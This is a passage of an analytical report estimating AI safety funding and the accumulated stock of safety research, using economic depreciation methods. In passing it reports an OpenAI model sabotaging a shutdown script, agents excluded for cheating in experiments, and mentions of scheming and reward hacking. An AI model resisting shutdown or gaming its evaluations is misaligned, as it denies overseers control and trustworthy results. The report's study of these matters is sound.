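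The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Both sums count some money twice because some funders also give through others. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

The figures in the 2026 column are uncertain. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put Longview at $350 million by doubling the rise in Longview's published total during the first half of the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

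Coefficient Giving dominates the total, but three statements about its $1 billion differ in what they count. In May, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. A hiring notice from Coefficient Giving (2026) that spring described around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. By September, Coefficient expected AI grants alone to exceed $1 billion by the end of the year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Biosecurity grants were separate, at more than $150 million so far that year.

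These figures are commitments, which organisations spend later. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in the whole of 2025. Its 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These two grants add more than $138 million to the 2026 flow if they are counted when committed, but about $58 million a year if they are spread over their terms. When commitments are nearly tripling, the choice of method can easily change the estimate by a factor of two.

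Money can also be held up before it is granted. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can vet the projects. He expects that each time Coefficient fails to hire a grant-maker, millions will sit in an account for another year. That money should be counted in a forecast of future resources, not in this year's flow.

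### Government money

Governments pay for safety work through their own staff and through grants, and totals for the two seldom appear together. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of events and grants from 2005 to June 2026, lists $159 million from the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million from the UK's research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. These totals cover several years, so they can't be added directly to an annual flow.

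There is little evidence for the dataset compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The itemised grants for 2024 to mid-2026, including government grants, total about $335 million, while Coefficient alone committed $351 million in 2025. The list therefore omits too much philanthropic money to show which source is larger.

Joint programmes create more double counting. The UK institute, UK AISI, runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that has awarded its first 60 grants for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in Manifund's table. An estimator who adds the whole fund to the philanthropic total and to company spending counts some of the money two or three times.

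### Separating technical from governance money

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the clearest technical figure. Grants from its technical AI safety team rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. No published figures divide the remaining $194 million of the 2025 total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding between the branches. Training programmes produce both kinds of specialist, and security work ranges from protecting a company's models to researching AI-assisted hacking.

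Coefficient has not published a matching total for governance. Since July 2026, two teams have made its governance grants, Watney's for US policy and Muehlhauser's for international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Each team could report its own spending, but the announcement gives no amounts.

For earlier years, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts 2023 grants at $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, a ratio of 1.3. Governance grants were only $0.4 million in 2018. But fieldbuilding is the largest category, at $326 million of the $764 million itemised across all years, so the ratio depends on how that money is divided between technical safety and governance. If one received 80% of a year's fieldbuilding money and the other 20%, either could come out ahead, depending on which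 got the larger share.

Estimators who sort grants themselves have to make similar choices. For *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, an analyst checked the websites of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants in 2025 and assigned each to one or two causes. This is workable for 89 organisations, but Trace, Manifund's larger database, covers more than 4,900 grants. Manifund warns that AI did most of the labelling and may have got some labels wrong. A sensible check is to label a random sample by hand, weighted towards large grants, since a single grant like Coefficient's $160 million to the alignment organisation Resolution outweighs hundreds of small ones.

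Political spending is easy to miss because few of the people behind it work at safety organisations. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that committees supporting AI safety had become a major source of money in the US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a committee set up to discourage AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the latest quarter. The flow for this part of governance work should include spending by both sides because they are competing with each other.

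### Why staff and dollars give different rankings

Spending on each branch equals its headcount multiplied by its average cost per person. With 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, technical work is more crowded in both staff and dollars, unless a governance worker costs at least 1.2 times as much as a technical one. If the testers count as governance staff, governance is more crowded by headcount, but technical work is more crowded in dollars once a technical worker costs 1.2 times as much as a governance one.

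That seems likely, because technical researchers need computing power and AI companies bid up their pay. Coefficient's letter mentions that safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, and its September post encourages grantees to budget more for computing and salaries. Funding can also grow much faster than staff. Coefficient's technical grants rose 3.4-fold in 2025, while technical staff grow by 21% a year on McAleese's curve. Measuring by dollars would therefore make the field look much more crowded after a year than measuring by staff would.

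Political campaigns, by contrast, add more to spending than to headcount. If a governance worker costs $200,000 a year, the $100 million that Leading the Future started with would pay for 500, as many as McAleese found in the whole non-technical branch. Government staff, such as the 50 at the European AI Office, appear in a headcount but not in any table of grants.

Neither kind of count includes what AI companies spend on computing for their own safety research, which could be a very large amount. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. McAleese's figures give about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. At an assumed $1 million each, their pay would total $90 million a year, not including computing. Donations in kind are easier to see. NVIDIA committed computing worth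 $250 million over five years, about $50 million a year, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### Work done by AI agents

A headcount measures the flow of labour well only if the amount of work per person stays about the same. AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision, have weakened the link between headcount and work done. Coefficient's March 2026 letter describes AI systems doing significant amounts of engineering, and notes that METR was struggling to find tasks long enough to measure the best models. It also says that better models have made empirical safety research more tractable.

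If agents doubled a technical researcher's output and raised a governance worker's by 30%, the staff McAleese counts would supply the equivalent of about 1,210 person-years of unaided technical work and 650 of governance work. Technical research would then be 1.9 times as crowded as governance, instead of 1.2 times. These multipliers are guesses, but a larger one for technical work is plausible because agents can run experiments overnight and check code against tests, while officials still want to meet a person. The governance multiplier is above one because agents can help draft legislation and read consultations.

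Spending captures some of the work done by AI agents, since someone pays for their computing. It is an imperfect measure because a dollar buys more agent labour each time the price falls, and AI companies run agents internally without buying them. Cheaper agents also make past research less expensive to repeat, which matters for the effective stock. For this year's flow, an estimator can list staff-years and computing budgets separately for each branch, then check whether the ranking changes under different assumptions about an agent's output. A headcount alone was a reasonable shortcut in 2022, but by 2026 it probably understates technical work more than governance work.

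## Adding up past resources and subtracting what has decayed

Anyone who wants the effective stock of AI safety work has a series of yearly figures, some of them guesses, and must decide how much of the older work still counts. Economists have the same difficulty with factories, machines and industrial research. They deal with it by the perpetual inventory method, in which this year's stock is last year's stock, less the part that has lost its usefulness, plus this year's spending:

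stock at year's end = (1 − δ) × stock at year's start + R

R is the year's flow, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that loses its usefulness each year. If a field starts the year with an effective stock of $200 million, loses 10% of it and adds $50 million in new spending, it ends the year with $230 million.

### From national wealth to research

The name "perpetual inventory" comes from the economist Raymond Goldsmith's *A Perpetual Inventory of National Wealth* (1951). Goldsmith wanted annual figures for the wealth of the United States since 1896, but no country had ever taken a full census of its assets on a common basis, and he didn't expect one to start. He could find or estimate what Americans had spent each year on buildings and equipment, so he added that up, wrote off each item over its expected life and corrected for changes in prices. Statistical agencies still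 use this method, and the OECD's manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) describes it as the most widely used approach to measuring fixed assets.

The economist Zvi Griliches extended the idea from machines to knowledge. His *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (1998, a reprint of a 1979 article) defined research capital as a weighted sum of past research spending. He thought it "quite presumptuous" to reduce patents, blueprints and know-how to one number, but saw this as much the same as adding wheat to haircuts in national accounts.

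Unlike wheat, most research results have no market price, so research capital measures what people put in rather than what they found out. Researchers in two fields with equal stocks may have learned very different amounts. This is acceptable for estimating neglectedness, because the divisor is meant to be resources, and how much those resources achieve belongs under tractability.

As Griliches pointed out, adding one year's research to another's also assumes no diminishing returns within a year. An estimator who thinks crowding matters can raise each year's labour to the power λ from the idea production function before entering it as R.

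An industry also draws on research done in other industries, and Griliches proposed counting a fraction of that research that shrinks with the "distance" between the two industries. AI safety draws heavily on ordinary machine learning, so counting only safety staff leaves out some of the work that has solved its easy problems. Griliches doubted that his data could determine the fractions for industry, and for AI safety they would be guesses.

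A constant depreciation rate is another simplification. Goldsmith instead wrote off each asset in equal instalments, and a law may stay fully effective until a legislature repeals it. But when many items have different lifespans, their surviving total falls gradually, and the OECD manual accepts a constant rate as an approximation of that pattern. It also gives a rough way to estimate the rate, by dividing about two by the average life in years. If the average project stays useful for ten years, the rate is about 20% a year. The figure of two is uncertain, since American studies found lower values and Canadian studies found values between two and three.

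### A shortcut for steady growth

Few people have a complete series of past spending, but when a field has grown at a steady rate for a long time, they can estimate the stock from this year's flow.

Let S be the effective stock at the start of the year and g the yearly growth rate of spending. If g and δ have both been constant for long enough, the stock also grows at the rate g, so over the year it rises by g × S. That rise must equal what the field spends minus what decays:

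g × S = R − δ × S

S = R ÷ (g + δ)

The effective stock is the annual flow divided by the sum of the growth rate and the depreciation rate. The OECD reaches the same formula by adding up what remains of each past year's flow.

Suppose two fields each spend $100 million this year. The first grows by 20% a year and loses 5% of its stock each year, so its stock is $100 million ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = $400 million. The second grows by 50% and loses 25%, so its stock is $100 million ÷ (0.50 + 0.25) = $133 million. As a check, the first field loses $20 million and adds $100 million over the year, ending at $480 million, 20% more than it started with. The second loses $33 million and adds $100 million, ending at $200 million, 50% more.

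The two fields are equally neglected when measured by annual flow, but the first has three times the effective stock. An extra $1 million therefore adds 0.25% to the first field's stock and 0.75% to the second's.

For a given level of current spending, growth and decay affect the stock in the same way. A field that now spends $100 million a year has a stock of $333 million if its spending has grown by 30% a year and none of its past work has decayed. It has the same stock if its spending has been level for decades and the stock loses 30% of its value each year. The stock is small in the first case because most of the work is recent, and in the second because most of the old work has expired.

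Comparing two fields by flow gives the same answer as comparing them by effective stock when growth plus depreciation is equal in both. Otherwise, the field with the higher total is less crowded than its budget suggests. If field A spends 1.2 times as much as field B, the stock measure ranks A as more neglected once A's growth and depreciation rates add up to more than 1.2 times B's. If B's rates add up to 30%, A's must exceed 36%.

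Most economists who study research use a depreciation rate (δ) of 15%, the figure Griliches settled on. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, explains why the choice makes little difference when they compare a company with its own past, as they often do, to see whether its output rises with its research. If growth and decay are steady, changing δ multiplies the company's stock by roughly the same factor in every year, so the factor drops out. Neglectedness estimates compare the levels of two different fields' stocks, so the factor still affects the result. Using 15% for both branches of AI safety means assuming that they decay equally fast, which is disputed.

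The shortcut can also be badly wrong when growth is uneven, because the growth rate has to describe the years in which the stock built up. Suppose a field spent $50 million a year for nine years and has just doubled its spending to $100 million. Without depreciation, its stock at the start of this year is $450 million, but an estimator who puts the latest growth rate of 100% into the formula gets $100 million. Coefficient Giving's technical grants rose 3.4-fold in 2025, so an estimator could be tempted to make this mistake with AI safety.

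### Cumulative stock and annual flow as two ends of a scale

If the depreciation rate δ is zero, nothing expires and the bookkeeping rule gives the cumulative stock. If δ is 100%, only this year's spending, the flow, remains at the end of the year. Rates in between give a result between the two. The table shows the year-end stocks of two fields that each spend $100 million this year.

| Depreciation rate | Field growing 20% a year | Field growing 50% a year | Ratio |
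|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (cumulative stock) | $600 million | $300 million | 2.0 |
| 5% | $480 million | $273 million | 1.8 |
| 25% | $267 million | $200 million | 1.3 |
| 50% | $171 million | $150 million | 1.1 |
| 100% (annual flow) | $100 million | $100 million | 1.0 |

Anyone who divides by this year's budget is therefore implicitly making an assumption about decay. If returns diminish because others have solved the easy problems, someone who divides by the flow is assuming that last year's solutions are already worthless, while someone who divides by all spending to date is assuming that a result from 2012 is worth as much as one from last month. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right for any kind of safety work.

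The scale doesn't cover monitoring or campaigns against paying opponents, where a flow is the right measure however durable the old work is.

If both fields have the same depreciation rate, the ratio of 2.0 in the right-hand column is the largest disagreement these growth rates can produce, and moderate depreciation removes much of it. Unequal depreciation rates can push the ratio further in either direction.

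### The starting stock

The bookkeeping rule needs a starting stock. Goldsmith assumed that small houses last 60 years, so to value those standing in 1896 he needed construction figures from as early as 1837. He admitted that most figures from before 1869 were little more than guesses, but accepted them because spending had grown so fast that the early years had little effect on his estimates.

The OECD suggests using the steady-growth formula to estimate the stock in the first year with data, then applying the rule to each later year. Any error in the starting stock shrinks at the depreciation rate. After ten years, a fifth of it remains if δ is 15%, but 60% remains if δ is 5%, and all of it remains in a cumulative stock. Actual figures for the earlier years are better, if they exist. The abstract of *Exploring the Relationship Between R&D and Productivity in French Manufacturing Firms*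 reports that a longer history of research spending helped predict a company's productivity growth.

AI safety is young enough that the starting stock is a minor problem. Only two organisations in the table behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* date from before 2010: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. McAleese gives each of them 10 FTEs, which would make about 150 person-years before 2010. Extrapolating back from his 2025 total at 21% annual growth gives about 165. Either figure is around 5% of the technical stock. The starting stock would matter much more in a comparison with a much older field, such as nuclear risk.

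### Putting old money into today's prices

A stock measured in dollars has to use the prices of a single year. If the cost of employing a researcher rises by 8% a year, a field that has spent $100 million in each of the last ten years has spent $1.45 billion in this year's prices, not $1 billion.

Rising costs also distort the growth rate in the shortcut. Suppose the first field's 20% growth is in ordinary dollars and costs rise by 8% a year. The amount of work its spending buys then grows by only 11% a year, and its stock is 100 ÷ 0.16, or about $620 million, instead of $400 million. Ignoring inflation makes a field look more neglected than it is.

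Choosing the price index is harder. Griliches complained that nobody published a proper one for research, and that the general index then in use gave too little weight to highly skilled labour. AI safety also lacks its own index. Pay for technical staff has risen steeply while the price of a given amount of computing has fallen, so a single index would misstate both, and technical and governance work probably need different ones. Counting person-years avoids the problem but leaves out computing.

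### Organisations that no longer exist

A web search in 2025 for safety organisations finds the ones with a working website, so it can miss those that have closed. This does not affect the flow, because a closed organisation employs nobody, but the stock should include its past work.

Economists who estimate depreciation from second-hand prices run into the same bias. They see prices only for tractors that are still running, so some include scrapped tractors at a price of zero.

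McAleese's technical table includes three closed groups with 25 FTEs between them: the two early institutes and a research group at New York University. They account for about 315 person-years, a tenth of his technical total. All three closed in 2024, and it would be odd if no technical group had closed in the previous fourteen years, so earlier closures are probably missing. His non-technical table doesn't record closures. If closed groups account for a tenth of non-technical person-years too, that table is missing about 300.

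### Person-years of safety work by mid-2025

McAleese published headcounts and growth curves but no cumulative totals, so the totals below are this report's calculations from his figures. They run to the middle of 2025, following an OECD convention that adds half the current year's flow to the stock at the start of the year. Counting all of 2025 would add about 300 person-years to the technical total and 250 to the non-technical total.

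The estimate for technical work uses 604 FTEs and growth of 21% a year. Assuming no depreciation, the shortcut gives 604 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 2,880 person-years before 2025. Adding half of 2025 brings the total to about 3,200.

Non-technical work has 500 FTEs and, according to McAleese, has grown by about 30% a year on average. At that rate, it had accumulated about 500 ÷ 0.30 = 1,670 person-years before 2025 and about 1,900 by the middle of the year. But he also reports that a straight line fits the non-technical data well. If staff rose in equal steps from zero in 2010 to 500 in 2025, there were 33 in 2011, 67 in 2012 and so on up to 467 in 2024. That adds up to 3,500 person-years before 2025 and 3,750 by the middle of the year.

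Both cases use the same 2025 headcount, but technical work comes out 1.7 times as crowded as non-technical work under one curve and 15% less crowded under the other.

The founding dates in his tables help to choose between them. Multiplying each organisation's 2025 staff by its years of existence since 2010, and including the three closed groups, gives about 3,000 person-years of technical work and 2,600 of non-technical work.

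| How to fill in the past | Technical | Non-technical | Technical ÷ non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady percentage growth in both | 3,200 | 1,900 | 1.7 |
| Steady growth in technical work, straight line from zero in 2010 for non-technical | 3,200 | 3,750 | 0.8 |
| Founding dates, with 2025 staff in every year | 3,000 | 2,600 | 1.2 |
| Founding dates, with staff rising from one person | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1.2 |

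For technical work, the estimates from the shortcut and from founding dates differ by only about 5%, which is roughly the work done before 2010. An exponential curve describes the growth of technical work well.

A constant growth rate of 30% a year describes the non-technical branch poorly. The organisations McAleese lists had 10 FTEs in 2010, 182 in 2018 and 489 in 2025, assuming that each one's size never changed. Going from 10 to 489 in fifteen years takes compound growth of 30% a year, which may be where his average comes from. But growth was about 44% a year up to 2018 and 15% a year afterwards. The 30% curve matches the data in 2010 and 2025 but is far too low in between, with only 80 FTEs in 2018, so the estimate of 1,900 is probably too low for these organisations.

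The straight line from zero instead overestimates past staffing. It gives 267 FTEs in 2018, when the listed organisations had at most 182, unless some of them have shrunk since. The line that best fits the table has almost the same slope but crosses zero later, in early 2012, and reaches about 430 FTEs in 2025. It adds up to about 2,650 person-years, close to the founding-date total.

On McAleese's list, technical work has a slightly larger cumulative stock. Adding 300 person-years for closed non-technical organisations would bring the non-technical total to 2,900, nearly equal to the technical total. Governance work would have a clearly larger stock only if the table omits many more governance staff than technical staff from earlier years. This is possible, since both branches have uncounted academics.

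The last row of the table replaces the assumption that every organisation had its present staff from the start with the rule from McAleese's 2022 analysis, in which an organisation begins with one person and grows in equal yearly steps to its present size. Both totals fall by almost half, but the ratio stays at 1.2 because the two branches have broadly similar mixes of old and new organisations. The technical total of 1,600 is implausibly low, since McAleese's separate headcounts for 2022 and 2025 imply about 1,500 person-years since the start of 2022 alone, which would leave almost nothing for the two decades before. The true technical total for the organisations he lists is more likely between 1,600 and 3,000, and the ratio is more reliable than either total.

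Decay makes the cumulative stock depend less on the years that nobody recorded. If non-technical work lost 20% of its usefulness each year, the straight line from zero would give an effective stock of about 1,950 person-years, and the 30% growth curve would give about 1,250. The two guesses would then differ by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2 without decay.

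## How fast technical safety knowledge loses its value

The perpetual inventory method needs a depreciation rate, and nobody has measured one for AI safety research. The rate matters less than it might because technical work has grown so quickly that most of it is recent. McAleese's figures imply a stock of 2,880 person-years at the start of 2025 if nothing depreciates. The stock is about 2,520 at the 3% a year that Cook and Corlouer assume for research, and about 1,180 at 30% a year. A tenfold difference in the rate changes the stock by a factor of about two, which is still large given that the two branches may differ in size by only a fifth.

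### What there is to lose

Past technical work survives in published results, tools, datasets, the people who did it, and the methods that AI companies now use routinely, and these lose their value at different rates.

A published result remains available, but it can come to describe a kind of system that nobody builds any more. Tools and datasets usually lose value sooner because they are made for particular models. Researchers learn little from a benchmark once every new model scores close to full marks, although they may find another use for it. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce deception, sycophancy and eight other faults in existing models, and used GSM8K, a 2021 collection of school maths problems, only to check that the training had not reduced the models' general ability.

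People forget things, and when they change jobs they take with them whatever they never wrote down, such as which training settings ruin an experiment without obvious signs. A method used at a company lasts until the company decides to drop it, which may happen suddenly.

Only some of these losses make a field more neglected. Suppose a company replaces its 2023 defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) with a better one. The old defence is worthless, but the easy gains have already been made, and the next researcher has to improve on the new defence. If the company then adopts a new kind of model on which neither defence works, easy gains become available again. An estimator should therefore stop counting work that changes in AI systems have made ineffective, but keep counting work that better methods have replaced.

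### Lost profit and lost knowledge

Most published depreciation rates for research come from economists estimating its value to the company that paid for it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumed 15% a year for all research in its 2006 accounts. A year later it switched to separate rates by industry, including 18% for transport equipment and 16.5% for computers and electronics.

*Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2020) estimates depreciation rates for high-tech industries from US government data for 1987 to 2007. Its model assumes that companies set research budgets based on the profits they expect, so the budgets can be used to estimate how fast those profits fade. Most of the rates were above the traditional 15%, and they varied by industry.

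A company's profits from research can fade while the knowledge stays useful. Sveikauskas (2007), in *R&D and Productivity Growth*, gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. One company launched the first commercial statin in 1987 and showed that the drug was safe and reduced deaths from heart disease. Another company later took over the market with a better statin. Much of the first company's research no longer earned it anything, but that research remained the core knowledge of the whole industry.

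The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), where Sveikauskas worked, therefore keeps a separate stock for the benefits that spill over to other companies. It assumes that applied research and development depreciates by 10% a year and basic research not at all, which averages just under 9%. At 15%, an investment loses half its value within five years and three quarters within nine. At 9%, those losses take eight and fifteen years. For 2000, the lower rate made the estimated US research stock 44% larger than a 15% rate would have.

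The statin case is much closer to AI safety than Li and Hall's companies are. Most safety groups publish their findings and earn no profit from them, and they benefit from the work even when it helps a rival laboratory. The spillover rate is therefore the better starting point for them, but its values of 10% and zero are BLS's assumptions. According to BLS's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), knowledge takes time to spread and therefore loses value more slowly. That supports a rate below BEA's but doesn't establish how far below. Even the estimates for private value are shaky. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021), a conference paper on pricing research and similar assets, lists patent renewals, accounting write-offs, production statistics and stock-market values as ways to measure obsolescence, and describes their results as very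 disparate.

BLS also waits two years before adding applied research to the stock, and five years before adding basic research. An estimate of neglectedness can leave out that delay, because most work already under way will finish before anything an extra researcher starts today.

### What shipyards and aircraft plants forgot

Know-how held in an organisation's people and routines may decay faster than published knowledge. The usual evidence comes from factories, which get quicker with practice. Economists traditionally measured practice by a plant's cumulative output, which is a stock.

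Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested cumulative output as a measure of know-how, using data from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel. They modeled each month's know-how as a fraction of the previous month's, plus that month's output, and estimated the fraction that best explained the yards' productivity. This is the perpetual inventory rule, applied monthly instead of yearly. The fraction was about three quarters, so a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3% of its know-how after a year. They concluded that cumulative output greatly overstates how long learning lasts.

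*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found far lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, possibly zero. Thompson rebuilt the shipyard data from original records in the National Archives, which let him account for changes in what each yard was making.

In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept only about 61% of its production experience from one year to the next while building its L-1011 airliner. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports that this estimate was also disputed, by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and knew what happened on an assembly line when output fell. The three looked at strikes, when workers were away but managers stayed. Costs at both companies rose slightly around each strike and soon returned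 to normal. Once they added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to a model of production costs, forgetting explained little.

| Rate | Loss each year | Time to lose half | Technical safety stock at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, basic research | 0% | never | 2,880 person-years |
| BLS, applied research and development | 10% | about 7 years | 1,950 |
| BEA in 2006, all research | 15% | under 5 years | 1,680 |
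| Benkard, aircraft production | 39% | under 2 years | 1,010 |

I would not use the bottom row for research, because economists found less forgetting when they had better data, and a published paper is easier to recover than a welder's routine. Anyone trying to measure the decay of AI safety knowledge directly could also face the problem behind the aircraft dispute. If a team's output drops after its senior people leave, lost knowledge could be the cause, but so could a smaller share of the company's computing power.

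### Staff who leave AI companies

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company losing safety staff. In May 2024 it disbanded its superalignment team, and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left that month. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told *Fortune* that the number of people there working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

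This was a heavy loss for OpenAI but a much smaller one for the field, because many safety researchers who leave one company continue their work at another. In December 2023 the superalignment team had introduced the problem of weak-to-strong generalisation, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for humans supervising a system smarter than they are. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues took the problem up again at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of those colleagues, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the original OpenAI paper.

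As in the statin example, an estimator who counts departures from one company as depreciation of the whole field's stock is using the private depreciation rate where the spillover rate belongs. The field does lose unpublished work, half-finished projects and the people who leave safety research altogether. Nobody publishes a figure for that last group, which matters most here.

### Three lines of research, years later

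#### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving it the score. They showed people pairs of short clips of its behavior and asked which was better. They trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions to train the software. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarization in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train its models to follow instructions, shortly before releasing ChatGPT.

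*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) still cites those four papers among its first five references. Citations show influence more than usefulness, but companies have adopted this method. If knowledge lost 15% of its value each year, work from 2017 would have kept less than a quarter of its value by 2026, which is plainly wrong for this method. A constant rate is an average over many projects, most of which have been forgotten.

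Even here, the Atari software is now obsolete, and in 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of the human judgements with a model's. But the easy gains from training on human judgements have already been made, so that work should count almost fully towards the stock.

#### Theory from before large language models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent much of the 2010s on mathematical questions about idealised agents, such as how an agent should reason about facts it hasn't yet proved, or why an agent pursuing a fixed goal would resist being switched off. Critics see little in this work that helps train language models. Defenders reply that it was always about capable, goal-directed systems, however people build them.

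Events have not settled whether the older theory still holds. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. That looks like the old switch-off problem in a real system, but researchers at Google DeepMind traced similar behaviour to ambiguous instructions. MIRI moved its priorities to policy and public communication in early 2024 because it expected technical research to come too late, which does not imply that the theory had stopped being true.

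This heated dispute has little effect on the estimate. On McAleese's staff figures, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together account for about 280 person-years since 2010. Excluding all of them, even those spent on work unrelated to idealised agents, would cut a technical total of 3,000 person-years by 9%.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in these tools, reported that they did worse than linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes are much simpler classifiers trained on the same internal activity. They did especially well by comparison on kinds of request that weren't in their training data, and the team made sparse autoencoders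 a lower priority.

Researchers continued to develop probes, the older and simpler method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far, to search for probe designs that still work in new situations.

The sparse autoencoder work still has value. Google DeepMind released a larger set of the tools for its newer models in December 2025. The negative result is also useful, since other teams can now avoid the same dead end. Testing an easy option leaves one fewer to try, whether or not it works, so the effort still counts towards the stock.

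### What it would cost to do the work again

Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and costs roughly $1,000 today. Counting the original $100 million in the stock of resources would make the field look far more crowded than it is, because a newcomer could now get the same result for $1,000. *Deflating Intangible Investment* uses DNA sequencing to show how statisticians might track the falling price of research.

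AI agents may be doing the same to parts of safety research, and the logic follows from logarithmic returns. If the marginal value of a unit of work is b ÷ (0.69 × W), and a dollar now buys c times as much work as it used to, the marginal value of a dollar is

c × b ÷ (0.69 × W) = b ÷ (0.69 × W/c)

so the right divisor is the old stock at today's cost, W/c. If agents can redo only a share a of the old work cheaply, the stock S shrinks to

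S × (1 − a + a/c)

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of c, at least for problems where a computer can score the answer. Wen and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model each method recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model use.

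Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for fixing model faults from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and earned $150 an hour. Teams of five AI agents worked on the same faults, with model use costing about $4 an hour per agent. On the four faults where a human idea achieved anything without damaging the model's general ability, the agents passed the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. Model use for that time would cost about $170 if all five agents ran throughout. Renting five graphics processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would raise the total to about $300, a quarter of the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

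With c = 4 and half of the old work repeatable, a stock of 3,000 person-years falls to 1,875. With c = 100 it falls only to about 1,515, because agents can't repeat the other half, which keeps its full value of 1,500 person-years. The guess about a therefore matters more than the exact cost saving.

Several facts support keeping a and c modest. The human researchers had one attempt each, while the agents' best score came from about 150 tries, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, and checking for cheating costs money.

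Moreover, every agent run began with a review of the existing literature, and Wen and colleagues supplied code for the older methods. The agents' bills therefore show the cost of adding to the existing stock of knowledge. Rediscovering that stock from scratch would cost more, though I know of no experiment that has tried it.

Results that are easy to produce may also lose their value quickly. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had used to develop them.

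Much of the older work has no score to optimise. Anthropic, announcing Chen and colleagues' study, called measuring the success of alignment research enormously challenging. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), an automated research programme has to produce a calibrated probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers), and no leaderboard can score that estimate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents and people building benchmarks together, found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas, and that agents couldn't reliably find reward hacks, where a system has gamed its score.

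An estimator also has to avoid subtracting the same loss twice. If an old result has lost value because cheaper methods now exist, the lower replacement cost already reflects that loss, so the depreciation rate should include only losses from changes in AI systems and from people leaving with their knowledge.

Agents also make everyone else more productive, which offsets part of the increase in an extra researcher's value. Suppose 600 researchers add to a stock of 3,000 person-years for two years before some deadline. Without agents, the total reaches 4,200 person-years, and one more person-year adds 0.024%. If agents multiply everyone's output by ten, the total reaches the equivalent of 15,000 person-years, and one more person-year, now worth ten, adds 0.067%. The tenfold gain in productivity makes an extra researcher only 2.8 times as valuable, because other people also use up the easy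 problems ten times faster.

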